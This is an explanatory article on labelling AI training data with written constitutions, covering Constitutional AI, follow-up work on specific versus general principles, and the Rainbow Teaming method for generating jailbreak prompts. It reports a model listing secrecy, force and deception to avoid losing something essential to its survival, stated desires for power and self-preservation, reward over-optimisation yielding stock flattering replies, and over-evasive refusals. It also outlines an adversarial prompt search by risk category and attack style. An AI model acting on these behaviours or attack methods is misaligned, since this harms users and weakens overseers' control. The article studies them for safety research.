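# Labelling AI training data with a written constitution, and how faithfully the labels follow the text

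## Why developers label training data with written principles

In constitution-based annotation, a developer writes down how an AI system should behave, and a language model compares, grades, filters, rewrites or generates training examples according to that text. Human workers used to make most of these judgements. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022) and called the written text a constitution. They chose the word partly because a short list of principles was enough to train a less harmful assistant, and partly to emphasize that anyone who builds a general AI system has to choose some principles to govern it, even if nobody writes them down.

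A principle is one statement in a constitution that can be used to judge an example. A sample is the example being judged, which may be a prompt, a response, a pair of responses or a whole conversation. The judge is the model that reads the sample alongside the constitution and outputs a label, which may be a preferred response, a pass or fail, a category or a score.

### How human preferences became training data

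A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Developers first train the model on a huge body of writing, after which it can continue almost any text fluently but isn't much use as an assistant. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers correct this by fine-tuning, which continues the training on a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests paired with good answers. This changes the model's internal numbers until answers of that kind become likely.

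People can say which of two answers is better much faster than they can write a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a paid worker picks the better one by a criterion such as helpfulness or harmlessness. After collecting many thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, the preference model, to score any response, so that the responses workers picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The main model then generates responses to new prompts, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

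No person supervises that last stage. As Bai and colleagues pointed out, the reward in RLHF already comes from an AI. Human judgement enters through the labels, and the model is trained toward whatever pattern they contain, intended or not.

Constitution-based annotation replaces the human worker with an AI judge. The judge receives the prompt, the two responses and a principle, and returns a preference. Under one principle from 2022, the judge had to decide which response was less harmful and pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Everything after the labelling step, including the preference model, can stay the same. Bai and colleagues used AI labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

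### The trouble with human labels

RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels, and some of the preference models that Bai and colleagues used for comparison were trained on several hundred thousand. By contrast, their own method uses 16 short principles for comparing responses. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, an April 2023 policy memo with the same title as the paper, describes the method as taking much less time and far fewer resources than collecting human labels on that scale. Anthropic gave no prices, so the size of the saving is unknown, though there almost certainly is one.

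Being able to revise the labels quickly probably matters more. Anthropic's earlier RLHF assistant often refused controversial questions, and once a user raised something objectionable, it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. This happened because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. By the time of the 2022 paper, the team was telling workers to prefer a response that explained the assistant's objection over an equally harmless but evasive one. But the team used these instructions only to test finished models. The comparison data behind the RLHF model was older, and Bai and colleagues thought it had probably still rewarded evasiveness. To correct that, they would have had to collect the labels again.

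Their constitution-trained model could be overly harsh in reply to harmful prompts, so they rewrote some of the principles to steer the judge away from overreaction. They reported an improvement, but only as an impression from reading the outputs. Revising the text still requires a new round of labelling and training, but a machine does the labelling. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *From Constitutions to Control*. With preference data, a change of priorities generally requires new judgements, whereas a developer can edit a principle directly. They caution that even detailed instructions leave a good deal of latitude in how particular behaviours earn reward.

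People who label responses for harmfulness have to read harmful responses all day, and Anthropic's memo lists sparing them this as a benefit. The relief is only partial. In the 2022 work, the judge took over the labelling, but crowdworkers had already written 42,496 of the prompts by trying to bait a model into producing harmful content (a practice known as red teaming), and crowdworkers later compared the finished models for harmlessness.

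The remaining motive, which gives constitutions their public appeal, is that a written text states the developer's aims, while a set of preference labels does not. Developers often keep the labels private, and Bai and colleagues argued that publishing them would not help much, since nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of individual choices. Labels can also introduce aims that no one chose. Workers may prefer answers that agree with the user, and a preference model will then reward flattery even though no one at the company decided that it should. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) write in *Living constitutions* that RLHF leaves the values unstated, while a constitution can be "read, cited, and argued with".

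That advantage is more fragile than the others. Labels from an AI judge are cheap even if they don't follow the text, but readers learn what a developer is training for only to the extent that the text determined the labels. If the judge mostly went by its own habits, the published document describes only what the developer intended, and the actual training target is as obscure as before. Bai and colleagues warned that handing supervision to AI further automates decisions and quite possibly obscures them. They went ahead anyway, partly with the longer term in mind, because AI systems already match or beat people at some tasks and human checking alone will not keep up.

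### Practices that resemble it

Human annotators have long worked from written rules, especially in content moderation, but language models can now apply the rules instead. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026), working at Cisco, tested how much it matters who applies them. They wrote a separate constitution for each category of harmful content, including one for harassment that runs to over 300 lines. They then gave the same documents to human annotators and to language models from three different companies, and had both groups label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a standard set of safety tests. When judging whether a conversation showed intent to commit a non-violent crime, three people failed to reach a unanimous label on 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for three models. For harassment,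 the rates were much closer, at 4.3% for people and 3.8% for models.

Berlin and Swanda reviewed the 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority disagreed about intent. Annotators had often filed a conversation under a neighbouring category instead of applying the document. They had also flagged things that merely looked alarming, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the decision rules. More training would probably help with the second problem, but the rules change often, and retraining every group of annotators at each revision costs too much. A model processes the current version with every sample. This doesn't prove the models right, because three models with similar training data can make the same mistake.

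A developer can also ask a model which of two responses is better without giving it written criteria. The answer then reflects whatever notion of "better" the model acquired in training. *MAC* (2026) describes a system for learning rules that mark private information in documents. When the constitution is empty, the instructions tell the annotating model to use its own estimate of what is private. The marked phrases have the same format either way, so a reader can't tell from the label alone whether the model was given written rules or used its own estimate.

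Having criteria is also a matter of degree, because a vague principle is roughly equivalent to no principle for the samples it fails to settle. When models from different companies read the same one-paragraph definition and disagree about a conversation, Berlin and Swanda conclude that the definition is incomplete and that each model has filled the gap from its training.

People also confuse constitution-based annotation with putting a constitution in a prompt. Companies that build products on someone else's model usually set its behaviour through a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's words. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* that for many commercial models these companies have no other method. Prompting produces no labels and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In annotation, the judge uses the constitution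 to label samples, and training on those labels changes the parameters, so the finished model can run without the document in its prompt. A company can rewrite a prompt in a minute, while a change to an annotation constitution reaches users only after more training. But Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) found in *Constitutional Adapters* that safety instructions in a prompt lost their effect in long contexts, whereas small trained add-ons derived from a constitution remained effective.

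Some methods combine prompting with training. Bell and colleagues, for example, place a constitution in the prompt and use a judge during training to reward responses that conform to it, so that the model gets better at following whatever principles a later user supplies.

### From 16 principles to 79 pages

Bai and colleagues chose the 2022 principles for research, in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and thought that a wider set of stakeholders should redevelop them later. Many were near-duplicates, worded as short instructions.

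The constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 for Claude, its commercial model, was still a list of principles. Fortune (2026) names the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service among the list's sources, and Beltoft and colleagues add DeepMind's rules for its chatbot Sparrow. They also observe that Anthropic phrased the entries as instructions to a judge, such as "please choose the response that is" followed by the desired quality.

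The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (lead authors Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), is a different kind of document. It is addressed to Claude, gives reasons for nearly everything in it, and mostly relies on judgement rather than rules. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) counts 79 pages, and *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts it at over 35,000 tokens, or roughly 26,000 words. It is still a tool for making training data. According to Anthropic, Claude uses it to write conversations where it might be relevant, produce responses in line with it, and rank possible responses, all of which can be used to train later models.

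A longer constitution changes the judge's job. In 2022 the judge received a single principle with each pair of responses, so it was clear which words applied. With the 2026 text, the labeling process has to determine which passages bear on the sample and how much each one counts. Gaebler and colleagues used a model to break the document into criteria that a judge could score one at a time. This produced 329 criteria in 50 subsections, about 60% concerned with avoiding harm or being helpful.

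The other main example is OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's "formal framework for model behavior" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, say that it covers conflicting instructions, risky situations, honesty, personality and style, among other subjects, and that OpenAI keeps revising it. It is more like a rulebook than Anthropic's text. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, extracted 405 separate rules from it. Each rule belongs to a section with a level of authority, and when rules conflict, the one at the higher level prevails. The top level, root, contains 190 of the rules, and the lowest, guideline, contains 108.

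### Measuring agreement between judges

The obvious first check on any set of labels is to measure reliability by having two judges label the same samples and seeing how often they agree. But the raw percentage of agreement can be very misleading when one label is much more common than the other, as it usually is with harmful content.

Suppose two judges each read 100 samples and each flag 10 as harmful, and that 5 samples carry both flags. Then each judge has 5 flags that the other lacks, and both leave the remaining 85 alone. They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 samples, or 90%. But two judges who each flagged 10 samples at random would also agree most of the time. Both would flag a given sample with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes 82% agreement by luck alone. Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

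κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these judges achieved a bit less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. This fits the fact that each judge flagged only half of the samples the other did. If one judge flags 10 of 100 samples and the other flags none, they still agree on 90%, but kappa is exactly 0.

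Correcting for chance agreement matters when reading published figures. Berlin and Swanda also ran their definitions on WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations in which harmful content is rare. With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations per 1,000; with the full constitutions, the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3. These raw rates are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because two judges who each flagged 1% of conversations at random would disagree on only about 20 per 1,000. Much of the improvement came from explicit exclusions, such as for fiction without a real target. Exclusions tend to reduce the number of flags, which by itself leaves less to disagree about. The drop is large enough that this is unlikely to explain all of it, but kappa would separate the effect of fewer flags from that of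 better agreement more clearly than a raw count can.

Perfect agreement between judges, a kappa of 1, doesn't show that their labels are valid, meaning that they measure the property the principle names. Two judges that flag exactly the messages that contain a swear word will agree perfectly, but if the principle is about harassment, both will be wrong about friends who swear at each other for fun.

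## How Constitutional AI labels responses

Bai and colleagues started with a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it would typically help a user who asked for help with a crime. They wanted to make it harmless without collecting any human labels about harm, and they used a constitution at two points. In the critique phase, the model rewrites its own harmful answers according to a principle from the constitution, and the rewritten answers become fine-tuning data. In the comparison phase, a judge uses a principle to pick the better of two answers, and its picks become the basis of the reward for reinforcement learning.

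The Constitutional AI paper came out in December 2022, and its engineering is now dated. Its models are far weaker than current ones, and developers have since found other uses for a constitution in training. But many later methods reuse parts of its approach, and its results already show signs of problems that later researchers measured properly.

### Rewriting answers under a principle

The critique phase begins with a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful model recommends a hacking app. A script then adds a critique request to the conversation, asking the model to identify ways in which its answer was harmful. The model writes that breaking into the network invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The script adds a revision request, and the model writes a new answer advising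 against breaking in. Finally, the script attaches the new answer to the original prompt and discards everything in between.

A principle in this phase is a pair of instructions, one for criticising a response and one for rewriting it. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 pairs. Many ask about harm in general, while others ask about something specific, such as misogyny, criminal advice or content unsuitable for young children. The script drew a pair at random for each round of critique and revision. A revised answer has the same form as a first answer, so it can go through another round, and each prompt went through four. The model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, so the researchers put a few worked examples at the start of the conversation.

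The researchers used 182,831 prompts. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them, and a language model generated 140,335 similar ones. Revising the answer to each prompt four times gives about 731,000 revised answers. To keep the model useful, the researchers added the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests, two per request. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the whole collection in a single pass.

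It's hard to say how much the critiques contributed, because they were often wrong. When Bai and colleagues read samples, they found some reasonable critiques and many inaccurate or overstated ones. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the first revision already condemns theft and suggests food banks. The second critique describes this answer as perfect. The fourth is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, apparently because the script had drawn the principle about children. Nobody had mentioned a child, but the final answer no longer mentions the law.

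Some of the overstatement in the critiques probably comes from the wording of the principles. Four of the 16 critique requests ask for the model's strongest argument that the answer was bad or could be better. This wording implies that the answer has a fault, so a model trained to be helpful will supply one.

The revised answers were still generally less harmful than the originals. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made small changes. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked only for a revision, small models did worse, but large models did almost as well. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. This seems a weak reason, because if the critique is often wrong and a large model revises about as well without it, readers can learn little from it about why the answer changed.

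The researchers scored the revisions with preference models trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every round of revision and helpfulness scores fell, though the researchers warned that high scores from such models are less reliable. Adding principles to the constitution did not raise the harmlessness score. This isn't surprising, since many of the principles differ only in wording. A single overall score also can't show whether answers became, for instance, more suitable for children. The researchers expected more principles to produce more varied answers, which would give reinforcement learning a wider range of answers to learn from, but they didn't quantify the variety.

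The fine-tuned model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than the assistant that Anthropic had trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than either. Its main purpose was to prepare for reinforcement learning, because a model that already gives roughly the right kind of answers has less left to learn at that stage.

### From a multiple-choice answer to a soft label

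In the comparison phase, the fine-tuned model answers each harmful prompt twice, and the answers differ because it generates its text partly at random. The script then gives the judge, a pretrained model with no training on human preferences, a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). The question ends just before the letter of the answer. A few solved questions of the same kind come first, each with its own randomly drawn principle. The researchers wrote these examples by hand, so the judge received a little human guidance besides the constitution.

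The judge doesn't need to write anything. The script simply reads off the probabilities that the judge assigns to A and B as the next token. Software usually reports these as natural logarithms. Calling the two log-probabilities a and b, the label for response A is

p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Suppose that the log-probabilities are −1.2 for A and −2.0 for B. As ordinary probabilities, these are 0.301 and 0.135. The remaining 0.56 or so belongs to other tokens, and the division removes it:

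p = 0.301 / (0.301 + 0.135) ≈ 0.69

Response A gets a label of 0.69 and response B gets 0.31. These are soft labels, which record how strongly the judge preferred A. Hard labels of 1 and 0 would record only which response it preferred.

Bai and colleagues made one such comparison for each of the 182,831 harmful prompts and added 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful response. They trained the preference model on this mixture. The gap d between its scores for A and B gives a predicted probability that A is better:

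σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Training adjusts the preference model to reduce the cross-entropy between this prediction and the label:

loss = −p · ln σ(d) − (1 − p) · ln(1 − σ(d))

For a label of 0.69, the loss is lowest when σ(d) is also 0.69, which happens when the gap d between the two scores is 0.8. This equals the difference between the judge's two log-probabilities. The loss is 0.62 at that gap and 0.98 at an overconfident gap of 3. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the two scores apart no matter how close the decision was. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones. They suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were a fairly accurate measure of its uncertainty.

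### Drawing one principle per comparison

The comparison phase has its own set of 16 principles, and the script draws one at random for each pair of responses. The principles set different criteria, so a blunt but safe refusal could win under one and lose under another. Three include an instruction for the judge to avoid responses that sound preachy, accusatory or condescending. Two concern only manner, such as which response is more cordial, and another concerns which response sounds more like something Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say.

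Suppose half of the principles would give response A a label of 0.8 and the other half 0.4. With one principle drawn at random, any single comparison gets one label or the other. But the loss is linear in p, so across many similar comparisons the preference model's best prediction is the average, 0.6. Random drawing therefore approximates the average label across all 16 principles, with one question per pair instead of 16. However, the preference model never receives the principle, so it can't distinguish a 0.6 that comes from conflicting principles from a 0.6 on which all of them agree.

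Bai and colleagues reported that using a mix of principles made the preference model notably more robust than using the same one throughout, but this was a qualitative impression. In a follow-up from Anthropic, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) suggested that averaging over every principle for every pair might give better data. They didn't test this because it would have taken too much computation.

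### Reinforcement learning on the scores

Once the preference model exists, the judge's work is over. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the usual objective for this kind of training as

J = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the preference model's score for that answer. The model in training is π, and π_ref is a fixed reference version of it. The first term is the average score over many prompts and answers. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model can drift toward odd text that happens to score well.

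The reinforcement learning stage used all the earlier prompts plus 491,142 harmful and 474,300 ordinary prompts newly generated by a model. The judge had therefore compared answers to only about a quarter of the harmful prompts, and it never read anything that the model being trained wrote during this stage. Any influence the constitution had here came through the preference model's generalisation from 182,831 labels.

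### Why reasoning made the labels too confident

Bai and colleagues also tried letting the judge reason in writing before it answered, a technique called chain of thought. They used the helpful RLHF model as the judge because it wrote better arguments than a pretrained model. Reasoning made large judges significantly more accurate on their test questions, but it ruined the soft labels.

A judge that reasons in writing usually ends by stating which response is better. Once it has written that A is less harmful, the next token is almost certain to be A, and the label comes out near 1. The label then mostly reflects how plainly the judge stated its conclusion, and hardly at all how close the two responses were. If a judge would argue for A in three attempts out of five and for B in the other two, giving its chosen response 0.98 each time, the average over the five attempts is a sensible soft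 label of (3 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.02) / 5 ≈ 0.60, while a single attempt gives either 0.98 or 0.02.

Sampling several arguments for each pair and averaging would solve the problem, but it multiplies the computation needed for labelling. Bai and colleagues instead clamped the labels, raising any below a lower limit to that limit and reducing any above an upper limit to that one. Limits of 20% and 80% improved the results slightly, and limits of 40% and 60%, which the team used for its main experiments, improved them further. Without clamping, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses.

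The effect is easy to calculate, because the preference model's loss is lowest at a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)):

| Kind of label | Label for response A | Score gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, no reasoning | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Hard | 1 | no upper limit |
| After reasoning, not clamped | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| After reasoning, clamped to 40–60% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Clamping prevents the very large gaps but doesn't recover the lost information. Nearly every label ends up at 0.4 or 0.6, so the labels are still effectively binary, only less extreme, and they don't show whether a case was obvious or close.

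Reading the probabilities directly may have been the better choice. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested this more systematically and reports that weighting each possible verdict by its probability beat taking the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases. With the weighted average, judges did better without reasoning first in 30 of 40 cases. Google's version of AI feedback, as Wang and colleagues describe it, kept both the reasoning and the probabilities. It also presented each pair in both orders and averaged the scores, since a judge may favour a response because of its position.

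### Testing the judge

Before using models to label responses, Bai and colleagues tested whether they could pick the better of two responses. The researchers already had 221 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but models could now get well over 90% of them right, so they wrote 217 harder ones. Most of these tested subtle kinds of harm, and in some the right choice was a harmless and helpful response over an evasive one. On the combined 438 questions, they compared language models with preference models trained on human labels. The language models improved with size and with reasoning, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. The 52-billion-parameter language model was not quite competitive with the human-trained preference models, but the researchers expected from the trend that larger ones would be.

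Two smaller tests used conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to bait a model. In one, the judge decided whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically in each of 254 conversations. The researchers excluded borderline cases by using only conversations that the crowdworker and an independent reviewer had both rated as harmful as possible or both rated as harmless as possible. In the other test, the judge assigned each of 287 harmful conversations to one of nine categories. Larger models did better on both tests.

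Soft labels also require the judge to be well calibrated. For example, about 70% of the responses it rates as 70% likely to be better should actually be better. Bai and colleagues found their judge reasonably well calibrated on the new test questions.

In the 438-question test, the better response was the one that Anthropic's researchers had ranked higher. The accuracy and calibration figures therefore measure how well the judge matched the researchers' opinions, not how well it followed the principle. A judge could do well on all of these tests by using its own standard of harm and ignoring the principle it was given.

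### What the labels did to the model

In the main evaluation, two models answered each message a crowdworker sent, and the crowdworker chose the better answer. The team used 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness to calculate Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, for 24 versions of its models. Only differences between Elo scores are meaningful. Kundu and colleagues convert a gap in preference-model scores to Elo points by multiplying it by 400 and dividing by the natural logarithm of 10. The gap of 0.8 from the worked example would equal about 139 Elo points, or a 69% chance that the higher-scoring answer wins a comparison.

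The models trained on constitution-based labels were significantly more harmless than both the RLHF models and the model from the critique phase, without losing much helpfulness. Labels made with reasoning produced a slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful model than labels made without it. The constitution-trained models were almost never evasive. When asked for the best career path for a woman, the RLHF assistant said it was unable to respond, while the constitution-trained model recommended any career she was passionate about and named several.

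However, this comparison favours the constitution, because the new instructions to crowdworkers penalised the evasiveness that the RLHF assistant had probably learned from its older labels. The experiment can't rule out that human labels collected under the new instructions would have worked just as well.

A separate measure avoids some of this problem. The researchers had trained a model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how successful a crowdworker would feel after trying to elicit something harmful. They applied it to 64 hand-picked prompts, with 256 responses to each. The helpful-only model became more harmful as training went on, while the RLHF assistant and both constitution-trained models became steadily less harmful. The scale isn't very precise, since workers differ in how they use it. The results still support the claim that AI labels can make a model less harmful, but they don't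 settle whether AI labels do so better than human ones.

Too much training on these labels made the model worse. It could become harsh, which the rewritten principles were meant to curb, and it could also add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. One such reply firmly rejected white supremacy, then assured the questioner that they were worthy exactly as they were. Presumably no principle on the list would endorse saying this to everyone. But if the preference model has learned to score warm and supportive language higher, reinforcement learning will train the assistant to use more of it.

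Bai and colleagues described this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. Rewording the principles, mixing them and using soft labels all seemed to help. For future work, they proposed collecting fresh AI labels during reinforcement learning, so that the preference model would keep up with changes in the trained model's answers.

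### One general principle or many specific ones

Kundu and colleagues used the comparison phase to target statements that human feedback often fails to discourage. When they asked Anthropic's helpful model what it would do if others wanted to take away something essential to its survival, it listed secrecy, force and deception. They chose five traits to discourage in a model: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on having its own identity. They said "stated" because they studied what models write and did not claim that the models want anything.

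For each trait, the researchers wrote four principles and had a model generate nearly 20,000 questions. A pretrained model with 175 billion parameters then judged pairs of answers, using one of the trait's principles chosen at random each time. Most of the principles are direct, such as asking which response shows less desire for power and control, but those for identity are less straightforward. One favours greater belief in the continuity of identity, while another favours responses that avoid implying that an AI has a persistent identity. A third asks which response best fits the views of Parfit, a philosopher known for his work on personal identity. The same pair of answers could easily get opposite labels depending on which principle was chosen.

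In tests that offered a risky and a harmless answer to each question, the preference model trained on these labels chose the harmless one significantly more often than preference models trained on human labels. It also penalised traits it hadn't been trained on, including narcissism and psychopathy. Performance on most traits jumped at a model size somewhere between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters.

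Unexpectedly, labels on answers from a 6.4-billion-parameter model produced a better preference model than labels on answers from larger models. Kundu and colleagues tentatively suggest that a small model's two answers are more likely to differ in meaning. A large model's answers may say much the same thing in different words, leaving the judge little to compare except wording, and the preference model then learns patterns unrelated to the trait. If they are right, a good principle and a good judge can still produce poor labels when the answers are too alike.

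The researchers then replaced the trait principles with a single idea, doing what is best for humanity. They worded it nine ways, such as asking which response is less of a threat to humanity. In the best-controlled version of the experiment, the judge relabelled the same pairs of answers to the same questions. Only the constitution changed, so any difference between the resulting preference models had to come from its text.

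The general constitution was slightly worse than the trait constitution at catching the five traits and similar ones. It did worst on identity, where the preference model chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, perhaps because an AI's views on its own identity have little obvious connection to human welfare. But it was better at recognising ordinary harm, and beat the trait constitution on a set of 500 comparisons for which four crowdworkers had agreed on the more harmless response. When Kundu and colleagues also used a broader set of questions, 97,706 in all, the preference model did better than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. This surprised them because none of the new data was about ordinary harm.

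The constitution's text made a difference. Specific principles gave finer control over the behaviour they named, while the general principle covered a wider range of behaviour. However, *C3AI* (2025), a later project on choosing principles, trained an eight-billion-parameter model and suggests that such small models follow specific prohibitions more easily than abstract aims like benefiting humanity.

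The last step was to train assistants on the scores. With human helpfulness labels mixed in, the assistant trained on the general constitution was about as helpful as one trained by the 2022 recipe and nearly as harmless. It was also much less likely to express a desire for power or survival. When trained without the helpfulness labels, it became evasive after about 250 training steps and often began replies by saying it was not designed or qualified to answer.

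These results are harder to interpret than the relabelling experiment. The assistants' preference models differed in their training questions and label format as well as their principles. The team converted the good-for-humanity labels to hard labels to match the human helpfulness data, but clamped the labels from the 2022 recipe to 40–60%. The scores for stated desires came from the trait preference model itself, using 65 questions that the helpful model had repeatedly answered badly. Separate multiple-choice tests also showed less inclination toward power, wealth and survival. On broader tests of personality and opinion, however, the assistants answered "no" to nearly everything because they declined to express any view.

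Kundu and colleagues considered the general principle's reliance on interpretation a potentially huge problem. A constitution whose only instruction is to do what is best for humanity leaves hard moral questions to an opaque model's interpretation. That interpretation will depend on the culture, language and period of the text the model learned from, and people can't find out what it is by reading the constitution. The researchers also warned that a model trained this way might look robustly harmless and then fail in unpredicted ways. Good test results don't remove this worry, because the judge's interpretation can be acceptable on the questions asked without being determined by the constitution.

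Kundu and colleagues' paper is also dated, and its size threshold is a poor guide to current models, which do far more with fewer parameters. Researchers have since tried the 2022 method on small open models, with mixed results. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that avoided harmful output on ten out of ten test prompts, against five for the baseline, with no clear loss of helpfulness. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) cut the success rate of attacks on an eight-billion-parameter model from 71% to 42%, but helpfulness fell by 9.8% and the model began repeating its closing pleasantries, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the revised answers. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested critique and revision on four models whose refusals they had disabled. Two of the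 models often missed the harm in their own answers, though they could still recognise harm in multiple-choice tests.

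## How Rainbow Teaming uses a judge to select adversarial prompts

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) collects adversarial prompts, which are written to make a model answer unsafely. Developers use them to find a model's weaknesses and then as training data to fix those weaknesses. A judge compares answers to the prompts, and its verdict determines which prompts the developer keeps. In Constitutional AI, the judge also compares answers, but the set of prompts is fixed from the start.

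Both uses require variety, but a program that searches only for prompts that work tends to find one trick and keep producing variations of it. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore used quality-diversity search, which keeps the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, comes from Mouret and Clune (2015), *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses which features should vary and lays them out as a grid, called the archive. Each cell holds the best solution found so far with that combination of features, so a new solution is stored only if its cell is empty or it beats the one already there.

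For safety testing, the grid had ten risk categories (such as fraud, self-harm and terrorism) and ten attack styles (such as role play, slang and misspellings). That makes 100 cells, with one prompt in each.

### One iteration on a small grid

Suppose the grid has only two risk categories and two attack styles. Each cell holds a prompt, the target model's response to it, and a fitness score. The score is the probability that the response is unsafe according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta.

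| | Role play | Slang |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Prompt 1, fitness 0.9 | Prompt 2, fitness 0.8 |
| Cybercrime | Prompt 3, fitness 0.7 | Prompt 4, fitness 0.2 |

The program first picks a parent at random, say prompt 1. It also picks a cell to improve, favouring cells with low fitness. If each cell's weight is e^(−F/0.1), where F is its fitness and 0.1 is the paper's temperature setting, the program picks prompt 4's cell about 99% of the time.

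A language model called the mutator then rewrites prompt 1 twice, first to make it about cybercrime and then to put it in slang. If the result still shares too much wording with prompt 1, the program discards it. This filter removed about 24% of the rewritten prompts. Removing the filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99% but made the archive much more repetitive, because one effective prompt could fill many cells almost unchanged.

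If the candidate passes the filter, the target model answers it. The judge, a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, compares this answer with the stored answer to prompt 4 and picks the more harmful one. It does this four times, twice in each order, and the majority decides. If the candidate wins, it replaces prompt 4 and can become a parent in later iterations. The other three cells do not change. The fitness score does not affect the replacement.

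A full run repeats this 2,000 times. Each iteration uses two mutator calls, one target call and four judge calls, so the run makes 14,000 calls, each covering a batch of prompts. Borrowing parents from other cells seems to help, since the search did worse when it wrote every candidate from scratch or only mutated prompts within their own cell.

### How much text the judge receives

The judge's instructions, which fit on less than a page, are to pick whichever of two responses is more unethical, illegal or dangerous, or the more severe violation of "standard AI safety alignment". They list three things that make a response worse, such as step-by-step instructions for a crime, and three that make it less harmful, such as a refusal. They don't define the ten risk categories or specify which category the cell belongs to. The judge doesn't see the prompts either.

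The judge's question resembles a single principle from the 2022 constitution, except that the judge must pick the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues drew from 16 principles, whereas Rainbow Teaming uses the same question for every comparison in all 100 cells. The phrase "standard AI safety alignment" can only refer to whatever Llama 2 learned about the subject in training. The lists give no weights, so the judge must also decide whether a vicious but useless insult is worse than a polite answer with two usable steps for committing a crime.

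Berlin and Swanda's constitutions for single categories of harm are at the opposite extreme. Berlin and Swanda wanted the most accurate labels possible, for purposes such as testing harm detectors. A short question may well be sufficient for Samvelyan and colleagues, who only needed a ranking good enough to guide a search.

Because the judge has no category definitions, a response about drugs can win a terrorism cell. Samvelyan and colleagues chose the cell before writing the prompt, partly because a classifier could missort finished prompts and partly because the mutator might otherwise neglect whole categories. These reasons are sensible, but the resulting category records what the mutator was asked to write, and the judge never checks whether it did. Written definitions are used mainly in evaluation. Llama Guard has one for each category, including four drafted for this project, and counts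 an attack as successful only if the response violates the category of the prompt's cell.

### Results from 2024

The paper's attack success rate is the share of prompts in the finished archive that draw an unsafe response. As judged by GPT-4, one of two evaluators, it was about 92% for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The rates are also far higher than the chance that any one attempt succeeds, because the prompts in the archive were selected through a long search.

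About half of the prompts also worked on models they were not developed against, when each model generated four responses. The highest success rate on GPT-4o was 66%. A system prompt that stressed safety reduced the success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B to 51% when GPT-4 was the evaluator, but only to 74% when Llama Guard was, so the measured rate depends heavily on the evaluator.

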